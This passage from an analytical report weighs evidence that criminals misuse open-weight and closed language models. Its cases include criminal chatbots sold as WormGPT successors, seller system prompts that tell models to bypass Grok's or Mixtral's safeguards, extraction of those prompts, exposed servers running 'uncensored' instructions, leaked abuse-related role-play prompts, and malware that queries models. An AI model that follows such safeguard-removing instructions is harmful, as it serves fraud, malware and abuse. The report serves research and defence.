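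The chatbots did worse when their output had to work in practice. They wrote 50 programs to exploit two known weaknesses in call-centre software. Only 22 compiled, and none worked against a test copy of the software. In a survey, 83 people recognised the chatbots' phishing emails 78% of the time, compared with 69% for phishing emails written before ChatGPT-style models were available. The chatbots' emails more often made urgent demands for account details or money, which many participants found suspicious.

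Lin and colleagues also looked for the chatbots' output in real attacks. Finding it there would have been much stronger evidence of harm than a working subscription. They compared the output with 71 phishing emails, more than 36,000 phishing web pages and the records of a service that scans files for malicious code. They found no match, but this does little to show that criminals weren't using the chatbots, because a chatbot's output varies with the request and the check for malicious code could find only exact copies.

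### The models behind them

The researchers identified eight backend models, two of which were open-weight.

| Backend model | Weights | Advertised services | Public chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Closed | 3 | 174 |
| OpenAI Davinci-003 | Closed | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI Davinci-002 | Closed | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Closed | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic Claude Instant | Closed | 0 | 14 |
| Anthropic Claude 2 | Closed | 0 | 2 |
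| Role-play version of Meta's Llama | Open | 0 | 2 |
| Uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 | Open | 1 | 0 |

Only three of these 205 chatbots, about 1.5%, ran on open-weight models. The other two services the researchers obtained were jailbreak prompts, which get an ordinary chatbot to ignore its safety rules.

The public chatbots make up most of the table, and their creators could use only the models that Poe and FlowGPT offered. The sellers of the advertised services had a freer choice, and one of the seven services used an open-weight model. This sample is very small and dates from 2023, when open-weight models were much weaker than they are now.

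For four of the seven services, the researchers identified the model from source code, network traffic or the page that hosted the chatbot. For the other three, they trained software to recognise a model by its answers. They gave the same requests to six candidate models many times, collected 15,114 answers, and converted each answer into numbers that represented its text and code. The software had a precision and recall of 0.87, meaning that about 87% of the answers it attributed to a model came from that model, and it correctly identified about 87% of each model's answers.

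The software could only choose among those six models, so it would have mislabelled a service that ran on any other model. However, its results agreed with other evidence. The name GPT-3.5 appeared in one service's network traffic, another service displayed its model's name to users, and a third linked to its model's download page.

Lin and colleagues write that sellers often use "uncensored" models, which are not necessarily open-weight. Three of the four services they place in this group ran on older OpenAI models that answered harmful requests with little filtering, and all three stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. The service that ran on the altered Llama 2, which nobody could withdraw in this way, was still available in March.

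### WormGPT's successors

After WormGPT closed, other sellers adopted its name. Simonovich investigated two of the later versions, which sellers had advertised on a hacking forum in October 2024 and February 2025. Both ran through Telegram, and the October seller's channel had about 7,500 members. Simonovich gained access to both and got each to write a phishing email and a script for stealing passwords from a Windows computer. He does not report testing whether the scripts worked.

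Simonovich then got the chatbots to reveal their system prompts. The February version also identified itself as Grok, and its instructions told it to bypass Grok's safeguards. A few days later, he obtained a different set of instructions, and the seller had added rules against revealing them. He concluded that the seller was using Grok through xAI's API, which makes this version a case of misuse of a closed model.

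The October version's instructions told the chatbot not to answer as the standard Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design. Simonovich has "high confidence" that the chatbot ran on Mixtral. The instructions are better evidence than the technical details, because the seller wrote them for the model and tried to keep them from customers. Mistral has published the technical details, so another model could have learned them from the web.

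Even if Simonovich is right about Mixtral, he does not show where it ran. The seller may have downloaded the weights or rented access from a hosting company, which could have kept records. He also suspects the seller fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material, but the system prompt alone could explain the behaviour he saw.

Other products combine open and closed systems. In June 2025, Cato Networks (2025) described a platform on Tor, an anonymising network, that offered separate models for writing code, summarising and translating documents, and reading text in images. According to SC Media, its operators used open-source models as well as commercial services from Mistral, Microsoft and OpenAI, which read scanned text and transcribed speech. Anyone counting criminal chatbots would have to list this platform as both open and closed, and the commercial providers may have records of only a small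 part of what its customers did.

The WormGPT name has stayed in use. According to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*, a "WormGPT 4" appeared on underground forums that September, with lifetime access for around $220. Versions that share the name may run on different models, so investigators have to identify the backend of each new version.

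### Services on sale in 2026

In September 2026, the British security company Sophos reported on Luciferus, a subscription chatbot, in *Devil's advocate?*. Its researchers had found the chatbot advertised on a hacking forum on 24 August. The seller presented Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and claimed that it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. According to Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, Sophos could not verify this and noted that training a new model takes a lot of expertise, data and computing power.

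Sophos believes, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Its claimed size of about 120 billion parameters wouldn't confirm this even if accurate, because other developers have released models of about that size, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The test of Luciferus's abilities was also limited. The researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. It replied with an explanation in Russian and some source code, which they did not run. This supports the seller's claim that the chatbot answers openly malicious requests, but does not show that its code works. The advertisement listed subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, while the service's website listed them under different names at $22 to about $47. Sophos could not explain the difference.

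A month earlier, the security firm ThreatDown had reported on another subscription chatbot whose seller promised unfiltered answers. Google listed its website, which had five price levels and accepted cryptocurrency. ThreatDown examined the code that runs the live site and found that the service's main functions relied on Grok, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). The chatbot's own answers were consistent with this. Code is stronger evidence than a chatbot's description of itself, because the code must contain the right address and model name for the service to work. The seller had no model of its own, and this was another case of misuse of a closed model.

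Investigators have learned less about several other services. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security company Trellix found a service that had a website and a Telegram community and promised ransomware and phishing kits, but could not independently verify the seller's claims. According to Red Sky Alliance, Trellix also examined a chatbot that was sold on Russian-language Telegram channels and gave new users three free questions. Trellix could not tell whether the chatbot ran on an altered local model or passed requests to another company's service.

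A third product appeared on a Russian-language forum on 12 April, according to ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026). Its seller says that customers can host it themselves and that it can plan attacks on a website given only the site's address. If it runs entirely on a customer's machine, it must use a model with downloadable weights. Trellix documented one attack program that the product had supposedly written, but did not confirm everything the seller claimed.

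### Scams, wrappers and the firms that report them

Many of these products are scams. At least three of the 14 services in the study by Lin and colleagues took the researchers' money and sent nothing. In a 2026 review of the market, the security company Rapid7 concluded that many services are short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names, although the demand for them is real. Sophos' *At the Moment, Adversaries are Skeptical of AI for Cybercrime* (2023) found that some users of criminal forums were also sceptical about language models and worried about using them in attacks.

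Not every service on the market is a scam, however. Nine of the 14 services in the 2023 study delivered something, and the researchers at Cato and Sophos received answers to malicious requests.

Other products are thin wrappers, which add little more than a new name and some instructions to an existing model. A wrapper can still help a criminal, because the buyer doesn't have to work out how to get past the model's safeguards. Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports that some sellers also claim to have connected their chatbots to tools that send emails, scan websites for weaknesses or check stolen card numbers. Even a harmful wrapper doesn't count as open-weight misuse if it is built around a closed model such as Grok.

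Counting advertised chatbots could also underestimate open-weight misuse, because a criminal who can run a model at home doesn't need a seller. ReliaQuest, another security company, reviewed forum discussions and found that most criminals try to exploit existing models instead of building their own. Some jailbreak commercial models, and others switch to uncensored open-weight ones. In their later study, Lin and colleagues found forum posts on how to build a private alternative to a paid chatbot, which is consistent with ReliaQuest's findings.

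Forum users also complain that uncensored open-weight models often write code that looks convincing but doesn't compile, or that refers to nonexistent functions and libraries, according to Cyberoo, an Italian security company. These complaints are fairly good evidence that people are using the models, because they describe faults that people would mostly notice by running them. They are also a reason to doubt sellers who promise beginners working malware.

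Most of the recent reports come from companies that sell protection against cyberattacks and can gain customers by reporting an alarming new threat. Simonovich's report recommends several of Cato's own products. Security companies also choose which services to investigate and seldom publish enough for others to repeat their tests, while Lin and colleagues released their prompts and the chatbots' answers.

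That interest doesn't make the findings false, and several of them make the threat look less impressive. Simonovich found that the two WormGPT successors were adapted from existing models, and ThreatDown found no proprietary technology behind the chatbot it examined. Sophos attributed Luciferus to Qwen with low confidence, although a firmer claim would have been more newsworthy. In a 2026 survey of underground advertisements, Sophos also said it had not validated the products' claimed capabilities.

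News coverage can make a finding look better supported than it is. CyberScoop and The Record, in *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, both covered the two WormGPT successors, but they relayed Cato's findings. The evidence that one successor ran on Mixtral still comes from Cato's investigation alone.

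## Scanning the internet for exposed model servers

Sellers of criminal chatbots have to advertise, but someone who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't need to tell anyone. Outsiders can still find some private servers that their owners accidentally left open to the internet. Scans are good at showing which models people run, but seldom show what people do with them. The clearest evidence of harmful use has come from servers and websites that leaked their users' messages.

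### How a private server becomes public

Many people run language models on their own computers with Ollama, a free program that loads a model and passes it requests from other software. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but owners can change one setting to reach the model from a phone or a second computer. Unless a router or firewall blocks outside connections, strangers can then reach the model too, and Ollama does not require a password by default.

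Scanning companies look for exposed model servers by contacting one internet address after another. Each address has 65,535 numbered ports, where programs can wait for connections. Ollama has a default port, and a scanner can recognise the program from its reply to a standard request.

The scanner can then read the names and sizes of the models on the server and a list of what each can do, such as interpret images. Sometimes it can also read a system prompt stored with a model. It can't read conversations on an ordinary Ollama server. Sending the model a prompt might reveal more, but this carries more legal risk than reading what the server sends to anyone who connects.

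### What SentinelLABS and Censys found

In January 2026, SentinelLABS and Censys published the results of 293 days of scanning for Ollama servers. They made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (computers reachable over the internet) in 130 countries. Roughly 30% of the hosts were in China and 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

Most hosts did not stay visible for long. The researchers saw 36% of them, about 63,000, only once, and these contributed less than 1% of the observations. Another 13%, about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of the observations, averaging about 240 each. The number of servers that strangers could use on a typical day was therefore far below 175,108. The number of separate computers may also be lower, because home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, and a computer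 with a new address can look like a new host.

The scans also showed which models people run on their own machines. Meta's Llama family was the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, and the order was the same whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days.

The owners are harder to identify. SentinelLABS could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Even for the others, an outsider usually learns only which company provides the connection, and only that company knows which customer was using the address.

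More than 48% of hosts advertised models that can call tools, meaning they can ask other software to run code or fetch files. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that owners have set up the servers to act on other systems. This is weak evidence, because Ollama takes the tool-calling label from the model itself, so a host can have it even if the owner has never connected any tools.

### Why counts of exposed servers differ

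Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) shows how much a count can depend on which hosts the researchers exclude. On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the Amazon hosts appeared to be running at least 49 services, while no host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, ran more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots, decoys that security companies set up to attract and study attackers. It removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

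The later study with SentinelLABS does not mention honeypots, so some of its 175,108 hosts may have been decoys. A researcher could also set up a honeypot that advertises an uncensored model to attract criminals, and other researchers could then count it as a real server.

Scanners that check only Ollama's default port miss many servers. Censys checks every port, and more than a quarter of the Ollama servers it found were on other ports. It suspects that some owners chose unusual port numbers hoping nobody would look there.

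Counts of servers that run llama.cpp, another free program for running models, differ even more. The security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 exposed at any given time in March 2025. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports 4,234 on 20 April, based on data from FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The number of servers is unlikely to have grown tenfold in a month. FOFA's results may have included old entries, or UpGuard may have used a stricter test for what counts as a llama.cpp server.

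| Source | Program | What it counted | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | llama.cpp | Exposed at any given time, March 2025 | about 400 |
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | llama.cpp | Search-engine results, April 2025 | 4,234 |
| Censys | Ollama | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Censys | Ollama | The same day, without likely honeypots | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama | Every host seen in 293 days | 175,108 |

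An exposed server shows only that someone installed a model and configured it carelessly, so none of these totals is a count of misuse. Most such servers probably belong to hobbyists, students and companies with ordinary purposes.

### Instructions that remove safeguards

The SentinelLABS study's analysis of system prompts comes closer to identifying misuse. At least 201 of the 175,108 hosts (about 0.11%) had the standard "uncensored" instructions that tell a model to drop its safety limits.

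SentinelLABS does not report how often it saw the 201 hosts, so the percentage could be quite different among the persistent servers, which matter most. If all 201 belonged to the persistent group of about 23,000, they would make up about 0.9% of it. If they were all among the hosts seen only once, hardly anyone could have relied on them for long.

The true number may also be higher because the researchers looked for instructions to ignore safeguards, and a model whose safeguards have been removed from its weights doesn't need such instructions. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face could therefore run on exposed servers without adding to the 201.

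SentinelLABS takes the repeated wording as evidence of a pattern rather than isolated experiments. That seems right, but it may be weak evidence of the owners' intentions. Ollama lets people share a model packaged with a system prompt, so some of the 201 owners may have downloaded the same few packages without writing or even reading the instructions.

The Reuters report gives a second, broader figure that is not in SentinelLABS's own account of the study. The researchers could see system prompts for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of these could enable harmful activity. That is about 1.9% of all observed models (0.25 × 0.075 = 0.019). The possible harms included hacking, fraud, harassment, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

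This share is about 16 times as large as the first, but the two are not directly comparable. The 0.11% is a share of hosts and the 1.9% is a share of models, and a typical host had three or four models. The tests also differed, since a prompt could help a fraudster without any mention of removing safeguards.

The 1.9% figure is based on the assumption that none of the models without visible prompts had harmful instructions. If harmful instructions were as common among those models as among the others, the share would be 7.5%. But the true share could also be below 1.9%, because the researchers judged only what the prompts could enable, and neither Reuters nor SentinelLABS explains how they decided. They might have counted a prompt for a security teacher's assistant as harmful, for example.

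Both figures are evidence of the second grade, deployment. They show that people were running models with suspicious instructions, but not that anyone used those models to cause harm. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, the company behind SentinelLABS, told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the published study does not document any crimes.

Someone other than the owner may also misuse a server. Anyone who finds an open server can use it to write spam or phishing emails, while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS describes this as a risk but does not report any cases. A scan would probably not reveal this misuse, because the server's models and harmless instructions would stay the same.

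### The messages that UpGuard could read

UpGuard had a better view of actual use because llama.cpp has an optional debugging page that displays the text people send to the model. The llama.cpp documentation strongly advises against enabling this page on a server in regular use. Of the roughly 400 servers UpGuard found, 117 had the page enabled and open to anyone. The researchers only read what the servers displayed and did not send any prompts.

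Most of the 117 servers showed nothing of interest. Fifty displayed the same stock test question about physics, and 44 had no recorded prompt. A few others contained quiz questions, public documents or standard analyses of software flaws. Three servers ran chatbots for long erotic role-play, each with a different model.

Two of these three received new messages frequently. UpGuard copied the text on both once a minute for 24 hours and removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which left 952 different messages. The researchers counted scenarios by comparing the first 100 characters of each message, where the system prompt begins. They found 108 scenarios, five of which involved children. Some of the text described fictional children aged 7 to 12 in sexual situations.

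These five make up 4.6% of the scenarios, but UpGuard does not give their share of the messages. The longest conversation had 150 messages, so the five could account for a handful of messages or for several hundred. The method can also undercount slightly, because it would miss a message that appeared and disappeared within a minute and would count two scenarios as one if they began with the same 100 characters.

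This is evidence of the third grade, because the researchers saw people using the models as it happened. It is stronger than the forum boast that the Counter Extremism Project found, since these users did not know anyone was watching and had no reason to exaggerate. It does not clearly reach the fourth grade, because the children were fictional and UpGuard leaves open whether the material was illegal, calling it "repellant, if not illegal". The law on such written material varies between countries.

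The finding also shows that the models were open-weight, which most evidence of actual use does not. A llama.cpp server needs a copy of the model's weights, and the servers listed their models' names. Despite its name, llama.cpp runs models from many developers, not only Meta's Llama. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1020*, which dates the finding to 11 April 2025, lists Llama among the systems allegedly involved, but investigators would have to trace each of the three models to its base before telling Meta or anyone else that the finding concerned them.

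UpGuard could not identify the people involved. The messages contained no usernames, and Greg Pollock, the company's director of research, could not link them to any website, according to WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025). He thought the servers probably belonged to individuals rather than companies. The messages were in five languages, which suggests that each server had users besides its owner. Some of the characters may have come from companion sites, where users upload characters for others to talk to.

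Two busy servers are too few to show how common such role-play is. Their owners may also have attracted an unusual group of users, so the share of sexual role-play that involves children may not be 4.6% across all use of open-weight models.

### The Muah.AI breach

A much larger leak had already occurred at Muah.AI, a website that offered "uncensored" AI companions and could also generate pictures. In September 2024, a hacker stole a database of users' prompts and 1.9 million email addresses, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024) by Have I Been Pwned, a website that tells people whether a breach has exposed their details. The entry states that many of the image prompts described child exploitation.

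The hacker took the data, which outsiders normally don't see, to journalists. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that in many cases users had tried to create chatbots that would role-play child abuse. The database linked the prompts to email addresses, many of which seemed to be personal accounts with the users' real names.

The breach revealed users' requests, but not necessarily what the site generated in response. Kotaku's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* reports that neither the hacker nor 404 Media could confirm that the site had produced the abuse material. In *Weekly Update 421*, Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, described such material as rampant on the site but allowed that the data might show only requests for it. *Muah.AI*, a public guide from Australia's online safety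 regulator, eSafety, goes further and says the chat histories indicate that people used the site to create child sexual abuse material. The requests are strong evidence of the third grade. Someone with legal authority would have to examine the pictures to reach the fourth.

The 1.9 million figure is the number of email addresses in the database, and most of their owners may never have asked for anything illegal. An address also does not prove who typed a prompt, since people can sometimes register with someone else's address.

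Muah.AI's administrator said that moderators deleted all child-related chatbots from the site's public gallery and its communities elsewhere. 404 Media found that a moderator on the site's chat server had told two users to message each other privately instead of posting there about an apparently underage character. The administrator also claimed that competitors had paid for the hack, but gave 404 Media no evidence.

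There is little public evidence that Muah.AI ran on open-weight models. The main hint is the hacker's remark that the site was "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together". Those projects may have included an image generator or a language model, but could just as well have been ordinary website software. The breach is therefore good evidence that people tried to use AI for child abuse material, but it only weakly implicates any particular model or its developer.

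### Leaks as a source of evidence

Companion sites have continued to leak user data. In March 2026, a breach of Cuties AI exposed 144,000 email addresses, prompts for adult images and links to the results, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach*. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* (2026) describes a breach of MyLovely.AI the following month, in which nearly 70,000 of the prompts could be linked to particular users. Neither account names the underlying models or mentions child abuse, and explicit prompts about adults are not in themselves evidence of misuse. The MyLovely.AI data also seem to include content moderation reports, which might show what abuse the operator already knew about.

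Some leaks include outputs as well as prompts. WIRED reported in spring 2025 that a South Korean image generator, which people were using to create child abuse imagery, had left thousands of images in an open database. The company shut the site down after WIRED contacted it. Images can provide evidence of the fourth grade, but they create the greatest legal risk for whoever finds them.

Researchers can't plan a study around leaks, because leaks depend on an operator's mistake or on a hacker who has probably broken the law. If the source is a hacker, researchers get only what the hacker chose to take. Badly secured sites are also more likely to leak, and they may moderate users less strictly than other sites.

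Leaks also harm people who have done nothing illegal. Help Net Security warns that criminals could use the MyLovely.AI data to blackmail users over their sexual fantasies. The reporter who wrote the Muah.AI story said in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that he then received more messages than usual from people who wanted the data or asked him to look someone up. Have I Been Pwned treats such breaches as sensitive and lets only the verified owner of an email address check whether it appears in them. Researchers can reduce the harm by removing identities before they study leaked prompts, but the police may need those identities to find people who abuse children.

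### What scans miss

Scans like those by SentinelLABS and Censys can't find a properly configured server, such as one that keeps Ollama's default setting or sits behind a firewall or on a private network. They also can't find a model running on a laptop with no internet connection. Offenders who exchange advice about avoiding surveillance have good reason to take these precautions, and the owners of exposed servers are probably less careful than the people investigators most want to find.

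Scanners also find only the programs they look for. The SentinelLABS study covered only Ollama, while the FOFA search found 6,077 servers running vLLM, a program built to serve many users at once. These studies cover programs for language models, so they provide little information about the image and video generators that people use to make deepfakes and child abuse imagery.

A scanner may miss a model's system prompt even on a server that anyone can reach. When an app sends its system prompt along with each user's message, Ollama does not store the prompt where a scanner can read it. Some of the three-quarters of models without a visible system prompt may therefore have had one.

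Censys tried to get around this by asking the models directly. After removing likely honeypots, it asked the remaining 10,600 servers about their model's purpose and prompt, and about 1,500 answered at least one of the two questions. The most common answers were stock introductions, and some models replied that the conversation had just begun and there was no prompt to recall. One answered that it was ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released. A model's answer about its own instructions can therefore be wrong, and the owner of a criminal service can tell the model to refuse the question.

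## Traces of open-weight models in malware, propaganda and published papers

People who run a model privately may still release something they made with it or built around it. A malicious program may contain the name of the model it calls, a propaganda article may include a stray remark from a chatbot, and researchers usually state in a paper which model they adapted. Outsiders can study these traces without accessing anyone's server. Traces in a program often identify the exact model but leave its purpose unclear, while an article shows what someone did with a model but seldom identifies it.

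### What a program has to contain

Most malware written with AI carries no record of it. Customers of a criminal chatbot receive ordinary code that a person or another model could have written. But a program that queries a language model while it runs needs a server address, the prompts it will send, and usually the name of a model. If a company runs the server, the program generally also needs an access key that identifies the customer's account.

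Analysts can often read all of this in the file. They find many suspicious files on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs. The uploader may be a victim, a criminal testing whether antivirus programs recognise the file, or a researcher, and analysts may not be able to tell which from the file alone.

### LAMEHUG and Alibaba's Qwen

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyberattack response team, learned that someone was emailing malware to government bodies in the name of a ministry official. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the malware, which the team named LAMEHUG, used Alibaba's open-weight programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's API to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the victim's computer.

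CERT-UA names the model without qualification. It has "moderate" confidence in a separate claim, that the attackers belonged to the hacking group APT28. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary by CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, says that Russian special services control this group. The summary omits the model's name, so anyone who relied on it would not learn that the case involved an Alibaba model.

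*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) named the same model and attributed the attack to APT28 without hedging. Google's researchers had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. This is strong evidence of the third grade, harmful use, because attackers sent the program to real targets. The attack does not show that the model made it more damaging, since an experienced programmer could have written the commands in advance.

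One version of LAMEHUG had "uncensored" in its file name, apparently because it was disguised as an image generator. The malware called the ordinary release of Alibaba's model, so an analyst who relied on the file name could have wrongly recorded the case as misuse of an uncensored model.

The attackers also didn't run the model themselves. Hugging Face, or a company that hosted the model for it, may have had records of the requests, although Alibaba probably received none. It is less clear whose account the attackers used. Google thinks they probably used stolen access tokens, which work like keys. The security company Intezer, in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, says it hasn't been established whether the program carried a token or obtained one while running. If Google is right, the account records would lead investigators first to the people whose tokens the attackers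 stole.

### PromptLock

PromptLock shows how analysts can identify a model correctly while readers draw the wrong conclusion about misuse. On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware, after finding samples on VirusTotal. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals files so that criminals can demand payment.

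The program used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier, and accessed it through Ollama, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The model could run on a remote server, so an infected computer might contain the model's name but not its weights. ESET appears to have identified the model correctly.

The program, however, was a prototype that Raz, Udeshi and colleagues had built at New York University to find out whether open-source language models could carry out a ransomware attack without human help (*Ransomware 3.0*, 2025). They had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. On 3 September, ESET updated its research page to say that the academic prototype "closely resembles" the samples.

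ESET had already called PromptLock a proof of concept in its press release, while describing the threat as "very real". Some news coverage was less careful. Tom's Hardware wrote in the subheading of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* that hackers had finally found a practical use for local AI models. PromptLock was ransomware that used a local model, but no criminal is known to have made or used it.

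Closer study of the code might not have settled the question, because a researcher's prototype and a criminal's early draft can contain the same model name, prompts and functions. ESET noticed that one destructive function seemed unfinished, which fits a prototype, but criminals also test unfinished programs. Evidence of misuse would have had to come from outside the file, for example from a victim, a ransom demand or a server that criminals were using.

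ESET learned of the error because the NYU researchers recognised their own work and contacted the company. If a company had written the same program for a private security test, it might have stayed silent, and people might still regard PromptLock as criminal malware.

ESET maintains that its findings "remain valid" and that the samples are the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That reasonably describes what the program can do, but as evidence about misuse of gpt-oss-20b, PromptLock belongs in the first grade, because it shows only that the model is suited to such use. Google's November survey of AI malware lists PromptLock as an experimental proof of concept without mentioning NYU, so anyone who combined that list with the academic literature could count the same program twice.

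### Searching for keys and prompts

LAMEHUG was discovered through an attack, and PromptLock through a file that ESET noticed. SentinelLABS instead searched VirusTotal systematically for programs that use language models. Its researcher Alex Delamotte describes the first method in a conference summary, *LLM Malware In the Wild*. Her team wrote a rule that looked for access keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, because those keys have recognisable formats.

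SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that, over a year, the search found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless files in which someone had left a key exposed, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

For the second method, the team searched programs for prompts and used a small language model to assess whether they seemed malicious. They found MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model, to write malicious code. It may be the earliest known malware of this kind, since it calls an address that OpenAI retired in November 2023. But The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack. Like PromptLock, it may be a proof of concept or a tool for security testing.

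The two methods differ in how well they can find open-weight misuse. The rule for OpenAI and Anthropic keys would miss any program that relies only on a self-hosted model, because Ollama requires no key by default. It would also have missed LAMEHUG, which used neither company's service. A search for prompts could in principle find both kinds of program. Security Affairs reports that most attackers use commercial models, but a search for commercial keys can't show whether that is true.

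The provider can also cancel a key. Google found an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that used a key stored in its code to call Google's closed Gemini model. Google disabled assets associated with the attackers and used the case to strengthen Gemini's safeguards.

### CopyCop's leftover phrases

Readers of propaganda usually see only a finished article, which contains no server address or model name. CopyCop, also called Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future attributes about 300 new websites that year to the network. It believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

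Some of CopyCop's articles contain remarks that a chatbot added and nobody removed. A false "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. An article from February 2025 included a reference to the chatbot's "knowledge cutoff of January 2023", the date after which it supposedly had no training data. Such remarks leave little doubt that a language model was used, but they are much less useful for identifying the model, because many chatbots produce similar phrases.

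The evidence that CopyCop runs its own models comes mostly from Dougan. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, he complained that Western models were poor at promoting Russian news. He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to use in fine-tuning. In June he told French media that he used his own models instead of commercial services, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama.

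Two other findings support Dougan's account, though he may have wanted to impress his audiences. Recorded Future found that a website linked to him had a login page for software commonly used with self-hosted models. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the network used its own servers, and the US Treasury has said that the GRU helped pay for them.

Recorded Future is less confident in its more specific claims. It says CopyCop is "very likely" using self-hosted, uncensored models, and that these are "likely" based on Meta's Llama 3. It also names two uncensored versions. In its summary, it says CopyCop is "likely" using them, but in the detailed analysis it says only that CopyCop is "potentially" using one of the two.

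The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Recorded Future chose the two versions mainly because they were the most popular uncensored ones on Hugging Face and in Ollama's library. That makes them reasonable guesses, but Dougan could have used a less popular version or fine-tuned his own.

The report also probably names the wrong version of Llama. It gives the closest match as a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a cutoff date of March 2023, but Meta's documentation lists that date for Llama 3 8B and December 2023 for Llama 3.1. The two uncensored versions are built on Llama 3, not 3.1. Recorded Future acknowledges that a model's answer about its cutoff date can be wrong. Even an exact match would leave many other altered versions of Llama 3 8B as candidates.

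Other leftover remarks suggest that the operators had trouble getting the model to format its answers correctly. Recorded Future thinks removing the model's safeguards may have made it worse at following instructions, but a model with only eight billion parameters might have made the same mistakes with its safeguards intact. Operators who use a more capable model, or check their articles, would leave fewer remarks for investigators to find.

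The articles are evidence of the third grade, since CopyCop published them on deceptive websites and Meta's terms for Llama 3 prohibit using it for disinformation. But the number of websites is a poor measure of the harm Llama caused. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted mentions on social media. The other 29 republished news from elsewhere, which helps make a fake outlet look genuine. Recorded Future thinks a Moscow think tank probably prepared most of the targeted stories and Dougan prepared some of them. A language model evidently rewrote at least one, the false report of a planned attack.

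### Military researchers who named Llama

Academic papers can make a model much easier to identify, because authors are expected to describe their methods. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. They had adapted an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters to create ChatBIT, a tool for military dialogue and answering questions.

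The researchers had little reason to misstate which model they used, so the identification is strong even though it rests on their word. The evidence about military use is weaker. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, questioned how much new ability so little data could have added.

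Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese armed forces was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which prohibited military applications. A few days later, the company announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Whether the Chinese project counts as misuse therefore depends partly on who was using the model. The project is clearer evidence of a licence violation than of harm.

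The researchers had also disclosed the project months before Reuters wrote about it. Reuters' contribution was to recognise what the paper and its authors' affiliations meant. Journalists can't find unpublished military projects this way. Wide coverage of one paper may also encourage other researchers to leave out their base model's name.

### Traces in another developer's logs

People who use an open-weight model for one task may use a closed model for another. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users were working on a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool supplied Chinese security services with reports about protests in the West. They had used ChatGPT to write descriptions of the tool and debug its code, but OpenAI said the tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama.

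The identification is tentative because OpenAI saw what the users typed into ChatGPT but not the finished tool in operation. It could not confirm that the tool had sent reports to anyone. Still, the code gave OpenAI information that Meta would not normally receive about an apparent use of Llama.

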